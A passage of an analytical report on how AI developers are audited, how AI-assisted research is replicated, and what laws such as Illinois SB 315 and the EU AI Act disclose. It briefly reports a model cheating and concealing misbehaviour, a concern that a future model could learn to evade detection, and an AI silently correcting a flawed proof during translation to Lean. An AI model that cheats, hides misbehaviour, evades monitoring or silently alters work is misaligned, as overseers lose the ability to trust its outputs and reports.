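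Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. The study doesn't establish which agency was right about each company, but we would expect this pattern if payment affects judgement.

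The law's Section 404 illustrates the cost of stricter audits. It requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and requires larger listed companies to have an auditor attest to those controls. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's part in 2010, after years of complaints about the expense. Much of the work in an audit doesn't shrink with the client. A $300,000 AI audit, the low end of the estimates for a short one, would cost 0.03% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion a year and 3% for one that earns $10 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not launch products if they had to pay for even a basic audit.

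### An auditor that takes no payment

METR comes closer than most to solving the payment problem. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees is stricter than it used to be. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers.

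METR accepts a large amount of free model use from the companies it assesses. It could in principle raise more donations to pay for that use, but only a model's developer can give it access before release. A developer can therefore put pressure on METR without paying it anything.

The terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report illustrate that pressure. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

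METR has negotiated better terms elsewhere. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It also offered them a "silent exit", which presumably let a company withdraw without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced this design. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave quietly, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is.

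METR has published criticism despite this. In a May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about use of the model was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Five months later, Anthropic expanded METR's access by giving six of its researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, and gave up its right to block their publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

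OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are more restrictive. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, and none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI isn't allowed to remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, which is a valuable protection.

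The four assessors also have different relationships with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Under this arrangement, Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor, though it may still do excellent technical work.

### Four ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues worry that when companies pay for their own audits, auditors competing for contracts will end up approving whatever the client does. They discuss several alternatives but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence.

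| Who pays | Independence | Expertise | Access | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Weak, especially if it also picks the auditor | Can pay enough to attract specialists | Easy to arrange, on the company's terms | The company, with the heaviest burden on small ones |
| All developers, through a pooled fee | Better, if an outside body picks the auditor | Steady income can support permanent teams | Needs a contract or a law | Developers, in proportion to size if the fee is set that way |
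| Government | Free of the client's money, but open to political pressure | Limited by public pay and budgets | Voluntary unless the law requires it | Taxpayers |
| An insurer | Good for losses it would have to cover | Must be built up with few past claims to learn from | Can refuse cover without it | Customers, through premiums and prices |

A pooled fee could be small. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to employ about 400 people at $240,000 each. That would roughly double the present workforce if there were enough qualified people to hire. But developers might run the pool themselves and choose undemanding auditors, so someone else should choose the auditors.

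The UK AI Security Institute, one of the strongest evaluators, is publicly funded. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. A government institute doesn't need to please developers to keep its funding, but the politicians who oversee it may want the country's AI industry to look safe, and a new government can cut its budget.

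Insurers have a direct interest in knowing the true risk, and there is a precedent for combining insurance with inspection. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. This worked because boiler explosions were frequent and each did limited damage. An insurer of frontier AI would have much less reason than society to prevent a catastrophe larger than its policy limit. Suppose a $1 million audit lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The audit is worth $10 million to society, but if the policy pays out at most $500 million, it saves the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer won't buy it.

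Paying auditors from pooled fees and having outsiders choose them comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, but it would achieve much less if developers kept control over access and publication. An auditor paid by the company but guaranteed access and the right to publish would probably be more useful than an unpaid one who had to ask permission. The company could still threaten not to renew the contract, but it couldn't hide what the auditor had already found.

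### Box-ticking and unearned credibility

Critics of audits worry that a weak one can be worse than none because people will rely on it. Gujarat's figures give a rough idea of how uninformative an audit can be. Under the old system, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit, but only 55.7% were. If all the auditors' errors favoured the plants, a reported pass was true about 66% of the time. Someone who knew only the overall compliance rate would have put the chance at 56%. With the same true compliance but the new system's lower rate of false reports, a reported pass would have been true about 91% of the time.

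The regulator knew that the reports were unreliable, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. This limited the harm they could do, but it also meant that everyone was paying for audits that served almost no purpose.

An AI audit may achieve little even when everyone involved is honest. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors often have a few weeks and sometimes only days, and that developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. A company can also pass an audit against its own policies by promising very little in them.

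Even a well-defined checklist can mislead, because an auditor who simply counts incidents would record any fall as progress. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared cases of GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to evade detection.

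Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures, follow up unexpected problems and withdraw conclusions when the system changes. They also want auditors to state in their reports how much assurance the audit provides, disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from industry jobs, and be overseen themselves. Most of these proposals would make weak audits easier to recognise, but not all of them would make companies buy stronger ones. Requiring many more audits could even lower their quality if auditors rush to meet the demand.

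Auditors have a harder time passing a check with paperwork when the checker repeats a sample of their work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Such checks could start with the parts of an AI audit that have clear answers, such as whether a safeguard was switched on or whether the company ran a test before the release it was meant to inform.

### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team can avoid many of the limits on outsiders. Its members can read the code and internal messages, talk to colleagues without being restricted to an approved list, and keep monitoring the model after release. They also have far more computing power than most external assessors. METR's external assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had found through its own monitoring and chosen to share.

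The obvious weakness of relying on employees to tell external evaluators about problems is that the company can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with external evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who has found a problem may now hesitate to tell an outsider.

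Internal reviewers can still do better if the company keeps them away from commercial pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit-rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The agency had published the second team's ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

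An external auditor could make internal findings more credible without repeating all the work. Suppose a company's internal team runs 200 tests and misreports 20 of the results. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about an 89% chance of including at least one misreported result. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and the company doesn't know the choice in advance. The tests also have to give nearly the same answer each time they are run, or the auditor won't be able to tell a false report from ordinary variation.

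## How do these costs affect scientific replication?

Scientists also check one another's work by repeating it. They can reproduce a study by rerunning it with the same data and methods, or replicate it by testing its claim with new data or an independent implementation. A reproduction can reveal a coding error or an invented result, and a replication can also reveal that the method was misleading, even if the original researchers carried it out perfectly.

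AI now has three roles in science. Researchers use it as an instrument, for example to sort thousands of political speeches by topic. They also study AI models, as interpretability researchers do. And AI systems produce findings of their own, such as the hundreds of mathematical proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026. Checking the sorted speeches requires correct labels to compare them with. Checking a claim about a model requires access to that model, and checking a new proof mostly takes experts' time.

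### Why researchers rarely repeat a study

Suppose that a published finding has a 30% chance of being wrong and that 50 laboratories plan to build on it. Each will waste $10,000 if the finding is wrong. A replication that costs $20,000 and settles the question would save them an expected 0.3 × 50 × $10,000 = $150,000. But each laboratory would itself save an expected $3,000, so none of them has a financial reason to do the work.

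Career incentives make the problem worse. Journals prefer new results, and universities hire and promote researchers largely for publishing them. A researcher who spends three months confirming somebody else's finding may struggle to publish the work, and one who contradicts the finding will have to show that their own error didn't cause the different result.

Journals could check more before they publish, but they face the same calculation as anyone else. In Cao's model, inspecting a piece of work is worthwhile only if

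g × Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably an inspection tells good work from bad, Δq the difference in value between the two, and c the cost of inspecting. Cao is comparing work that draws on years of human learning with output that merely resembles it, but the condition applies equally to careful and careless studies. If a careful study is worth $10,000 more than a careless one and g is 0.5, an inspection is worth up to $5,000. If AI makes careless studies look more polished and g falls to 0.1, it is worth only $1,000, which buys very little of an expert's time.

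Once journals stop inspecting studies, they reward careful and careless work equally. Suppose a careful study is worth 10 and a careless one 2, half of all studies are careful, and every author receives the average value, 6. If a careful study takes resources worth 7 to produce and a careless one takes resources worth 1, only careless work leaves its author better off. As careful researchers give up, the average falls toward 2. This model leaves out scientists' wish to be right, which probably slows the decline a good deal.

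### When AI labels the data

Social scientists often have to label texts before they can analyse them, and large language models (LLMs) do this much more cheaply than research assistants. The results depend on which model the researchers choose and how they word its instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether through honest mistakes or deliberate manipulation.

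Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, collecting 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those that human labels supported. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

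A hypothetical case shows how an accurate model can produce a false finding. Two parties each devote 30% of their speeches to the economy. A model recognises all of these speeches, but it wrongly labels 5% of the first party's other speeches and 10% of the second's as economic, perhaps because the second party uses more financial metaphors. The model is right about 95% of the time, yet it estimates the shares at 33.5% and 37%. With 5,000 speeches from each party, the standard error of that gap is about one percentage point, so the study will report a clear difference where none exists. Adding more speeches would only make the false result look more certain.

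A small number of human labels can be more useful than a huge number of AI labels. With just 100 human labels and no AI labels, Baumann and colleagues found false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and AI labels without correcting for the model's errors. But small samples miss real effects. If 30% of one party's speeches and 40% of the other's had some trait, a researcher with 50 speeches from each would detect the difference less than one time in five. Statistical corrections that combine human and AI labels also miss real effects. They brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

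Baumann and colleagues found that rewording the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Yet with a few models and a handful of rewordings, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Both findings can hold because no wording reliably improves the labels, but each gives slightly different results, so a researcher who tries enough of them can report the one they like. Readers of the paper would have almost no way to tell that this had happened.

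The 31% figure is probably too high for the best models of late 2026, since stronger models did better in the study. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so it counts the human coders' mistakes as the model's. But the risk was greatest for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%, and a somewhat better model won't remove that risk.

Checking the labels is a small burden compared with most of the costs in earlier sections. At one label a minute, 100 labels take less than two hours and 1,000 take about 17. Yet Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending AI for this work disregarded validation. They suggest that researchers register their choice of model and instructions in advance and report every combination they tried. That would help replicators more than the usual practice of sharing code, because rerunning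 the original code with the original model will produce the same faulty labels and the same wrong conclusion.

### When nobody can rerun the model

Replicators often can't rerun a study on the same model. More than 80% of the papers in Baumann and colleagues' review tested models from OpenAI's GPT family, most of which run only on computers that the company or its partners control. The company can retire a model, or change it without changing its name. A researcher who then gets a different result can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the model has changed. Using a fixed, dated version of a model avoids this problem until the company withdraws that version.

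The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had this problem because OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of the agents. OpenAI did so for safety, but retiring the model to save money would have had the same effect on replication.

Researchers can limit the damage by saving every instruction and output, which costs almost nothing. Other people can then repeat the statistical analysis and relabel a sample by hand, even when the model is no longer available, but they can't test whether the model would have given different labels to slightly different texts.

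Open weights protect replication much better, because a downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. A replicator can rerun the study years later, change one detail at a time and look at the model's internal activity. They need suitable hardware, and they may have to accept a model that does the task less well than the best closed one. That is often a sensible trade for a study of party manifestos, but an open model is less useful to somebody studying a closed model itself.

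### Interpretability results in other laboratories

Interpretability research has one of the better replication records in the study of AI, thanks to open weights. After Anthropic published its method for drawing attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches an answer, several groups rebuilt it. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote the circuit-tracer library, the research group EleutherAI wrote another, and Goodfire built a version for its own use. Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though with gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret.

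This is good evidence that the software works outside the laboratory that invented it, but weaker evidence for the original discoveries. Anthropic had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are closed, while the other groups used small open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and often studied simpler behaviours. Finding similar steps in Gemma makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more plausible but doesn't test it. Some Anthropic researchers also helped write the review.

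Even when separate teams study the same model, they can describe it differently. Given the words "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this, and Goodfire later re-examined it with cross-layer transcoders, the networks that stand in for parts of a model in an attribution graph. Goodfire found many narrow rules. One feature, for example, was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help with the task. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Goodfire's account differs somewhat from the earlier one, probably because transcoders favour features that are rarely active.

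A replication with a different kind of tool is worth more than several with the same one. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task, which are built with transcoders, show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up geometric structures like the helix because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. If so, ten laboratories that used transcoders could all find the lookup table and be misled.

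Replication results can depend on chance as well as on the choice of tool. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders start from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data might divide a model's activity into different features. A replicator who downloads the original autoencoder would not see this variation, because they would be reusing the result of a single run. Training a second autoencoder on one layer of a small model can cost less than $100 in computing, so researchers can afford to do this to check the features that matter most to a conclusion. Retraining a collection the size of Gemma Scope would be far too expensive for most of them.

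Results on open models may also fail to carry over to closed frontier models, and sometimes they don't carry over even between small models. When Lindsey and colleagues added a direct connection to single-layer transcoders, it didn't significantly improve results on GPT-2 but seemed to help somewhat on a Llama model with a billion parameters. A frontier model differs from both in size and training, and extending attribution graphs to larger open models was still work in progress when the review came out. The developer of a closed model could run outsiders' experiments on it and publish the results, but readers would need a reason to trust the developer.

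### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to an internal frontier model. The manuscripts cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

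In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten results at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, not counting the work of writing them up. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 40 hours to check one such result, the check costs $4,000, or 20 times as much as finding it.

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said that it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

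The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised after one day are only 2.4% of the total, but hardly anybody could have read the rest by then. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a machine-checked proof. By late November, about 42% of the main results had such a proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the others.

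The way OpenAI chose the manuscripts makes errors more likely than the model's ability alone would suggest. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose the model solved 350 of them and, for 1% of the other 3,650, wrote a false proof whose error nobody at OpenAI noticed. About 37 of the 387 published results, or nearly 10%, would then be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate this risk.

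Poor writing leaves more of the work to the reader. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Ordinary peer review gives authors a reason to explain their proofs, because an unreadable proof risks rejection. OpenAI could publish without a referee's approval, so mathematicians who care about these problems have to decide whether to do the explaining themselves.

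Anyone with enough expertise can check a proof without the model that wrote it, but checking the proofs doesn't test OpenAI's claims about how the model found them. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland therefore advises people to treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

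OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach later that month. It said a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This spares other mathematicians from wasting months on a false proof. But it limits the checking to five people and leaves everyone else with a claim they can't examine.

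### What a machine-checked proof settles

A mathematician can avoid most of the work of checking a proof if somebody has written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that every step follows logically from the definitions and earlier steps. Anyone can repeat the check on their own computer without expertise. The September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with Lean code of this kind.

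A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the author claims to have proved. If a programmer accidentally required a number to be both greater than two and less than two, the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about it, because no such number exists. The mistakes in a real project would be subtler, such as a definition that leaves out the difficult cases. An expert has to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

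A paper's written argument may also differ from the one in its code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof they supplied used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x = 0. Astra silently corrected the factors and produced a valid Lean proof. A reader who saw only that the code passed would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was sound.

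Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof too. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

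If both proofs are correct, the theorem still holds, but the mismatch between them matters to anyone who wants to use the paper's methods, because the Lean code verifies the theorem and not the steps a reader would borrow. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate faithfully in every case. This rules out a fully general method, but it doesn't prevent people or programs from comparing a particular paper with its code.

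The effort needed to write the code varies widely. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an 18-page proof about distances between points in the plane became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of the extra work went into formalising a deep earlier result that the proof relied on, which nobody had yet put into Lean. Later proofs can reuse that work, so formalising should take less effort as the library of finished results grows.

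### Is checking getting cheaper as fast as producing?

Results may be easier to check in mathematics. All ten results in OpenAI's August release had Lean code, and AI can help check whether such code matches the paper, which Lean does not do. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for mismatches in one step of the Navier–Stokes paper, it found a missing derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They had to tell it which step to examine and confirm its answer, but it saved them from searching through thousands of lines of code.

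AI checks without a formal proof are harder to rely on. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent October results, it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have found a real flaw, or it may give the same answer about any claimed progress on a famous problem, even when the proof is correct. To find out, somebody would have to give it both correct proofs and proofs with planted errors, and count how often it rejected each kind.

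Outside mathematics, the production of papers seems to be well ahead of checking. Cao cites a study of papers that look for simple statistical links in NHANES, an American health survey. The number of these papers had been steady for nearly a decade, then rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't prove it. A second study found that many of these papers examine the same pair of variables. Because they draw on the same survey, a flaw in its data would affect them all, so they aren't independent replications.

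Reviewers don't always do even very quick checks. At ICLR, a major AI conference, a report on submissions for 2026 found invented citations in at least 50 of the 300 papers it examined, although three to five experts had reviewed each one. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, and software could do much of it. But reviewers are mostly unpaid, and nobody blames them for missing a false citation. The conference could require authors to submit a link to every source, which would take careful authors very little time.

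Software security has a similar problem because somebody has to try to reproduce each reported flaw. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports sent to cURL, a widely used open-source project, were valid, so its maintainers had to examine about 20 reports for each real flaw. About a fifth of the reports were recognised as AI-written. Even if all of those were worthless, blocking them would have raised the valid share to only about 6%. AI added to the maintainers' work, but most of the bad reports apparently came from people, or from AI that nobody recognised.

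Cheaper replication could still lead researchers to replicate more. In the example of the 50 laboratories, if AI cut the cost of the replication from $20,000 to $2,000, any one laboratory could justify running it to save itself $3,000. But AI also makes new studies cheaper, and a researcher who can produce a new paper for $2,000 will usually gain more from doing so than from checking an old one. If there are also ten times as many findings, fewer laboratories will build on each, and many findings won't be worth checking even at the lower price.

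One response is to make the producer pay for some of the checking. OpenAI has said that it will fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand its results. At the assumed $4,000 each, a full expert check of all 372 would cost about $1.5 million, which is small for OpenAI. But money would not create more experts in each field, and the few who can judge a particular proof may prefer to work on their own problems.

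## How much can the public and regulators find out?

People outside an AI company mostly know only what it chooses to publish, and some companies publish far more than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive.

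The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its disclosures are true. Developers were especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their models after release. Secrecy about computing power also creates a legal problem, because several new laws cover companies based on how much of it they use.

These laws require some disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York will require the same from January 2027. Illinois is the first American state to add a compulsory audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had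 passed a similar audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

### From the developer's files to the public

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

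Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before its staff use the model widely, but tests one model three weeks late. To find out, the public depends on an auditor to notice and report the delay, and on the developer to leave it in the published report.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes and copies. To spot the delay, the auditor must compare the date of the test with records of when staff used the model, which is harder without notes. The Act also doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to run its own tests. An auditor who sees only records may be able to confirm that the test took place but not that its result was right.

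An employee could tell the auditor about the delay. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list external auditors. That omission matters after the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed staff for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. An employee who wants legal protection would do better to report to the attorney general.

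If the auditor notices the delay, it must decide whether three weeks is a material deviation from the framework. It doesn't have to report a delay it considers immaterial.

The finished report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. In the example, it might remove the model's name and the dates, so that readers learn only that the developer once departed from its testing schedule.

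State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. They may therefore learn no more from the audit than anyone who visits the company's website. (The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.)

Officials receive other information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The Illinois General Assembly exempted both the reports and the summaries from public-records requests. The agency will publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents every year, starting by January 2029. Only a few companies are large enough for most of these rules to apply, so the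 agency may have to keep its descriptions vague to prevent readers from identifying the companies involved.

Small losses of information at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the auditor has a 70% chance of seeing the evidence of a fault, an 80% chance of then reporting it, a 75% chance that the finding survives redaction in a recognisable form, and a 50% chance that an outsider then notices its significance. The chance that the public learns of the fault is

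0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 21%.

Improving the auditor's access from 70% to 90% would raise this to 27%, while improving the outsiders' chance from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better access for auditors may achieve little if nobody has the time or expertise to read their reports.

A state may need only one analyst to read the reports. If ten companies each submit one audit report and four quarterly summaries a year, the state receives 50 documents. At two working days per document, the analyst could read them all in 100 working days. Checking whether the documents are true could take far longer, as the outside investigation of a single incident at OpenAI showed.

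Illinois can also recover the cost of administering the Act from the developers. If it spent $3 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $300,000, about the price of a short audit. Recruiting people who can judge the reports is therefore likely to be harder than funding the work. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has raised the same concern about federal agencies.

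### How the main regimes compare

By early December 2026, Illinois, California and the European Union had passed laws that provide for outside checks on AI developers, and the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies. The table compares these arrangements with recent cases in which developers let evaluators work inside their offices.

| Regime | Who it covers | What outsiders check | Who chooses them | What the public sees | If the company fails |
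|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | The company | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors, and companies that volunteer | Risks of a system, or controls needed to comply with state law | The company | Criteria for approving auditors | No penalty under SB 813 |
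| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The European Commission | Summary of training data | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Model safety and internal controls | The company | No publication duty among the December milestones | No legal penalty |
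| Embedded evaluators | Companies that invite them | Whatever the agreement allows | The company | Whatever the agreement allows | No legal penalty |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. The auditors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

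AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together, AB 1405 and SB 813 could make it easier to tell a competent auditor from a bad one, but they do much less to make auditors' findings public. SB 813 requires approved organisations to send the state an annual report on their methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't require the report to include their findings about particular companies.

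A company might still volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives careful companies some reason to buy an audit, but it also gives one to careless companies that can find a lenient auditor, so the state's power to suspend or remove auditors is important.

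The European Union gives its regulator the strongest powers of the group. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers have applied since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

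A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, helps the Commission decide where to look. According to TNW, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when a model presents a concrete risk across the Union, which lets the Commission start using its investigative powers. Twenty members, a third of the panel, can also ask the Commission to demand documents. The panel partly makes up for the Commission's shortage of staff, because the experts don't all have to work for the Commission. But experts outside a company can alert the Commission only to what they can detect, and a model used internally may leave few signs.

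The White House accord of September 2026 commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. An independent committee of each board "will aim to" have met by then to review compliance. None of the milestones in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) involves publishing the auditor's findings.

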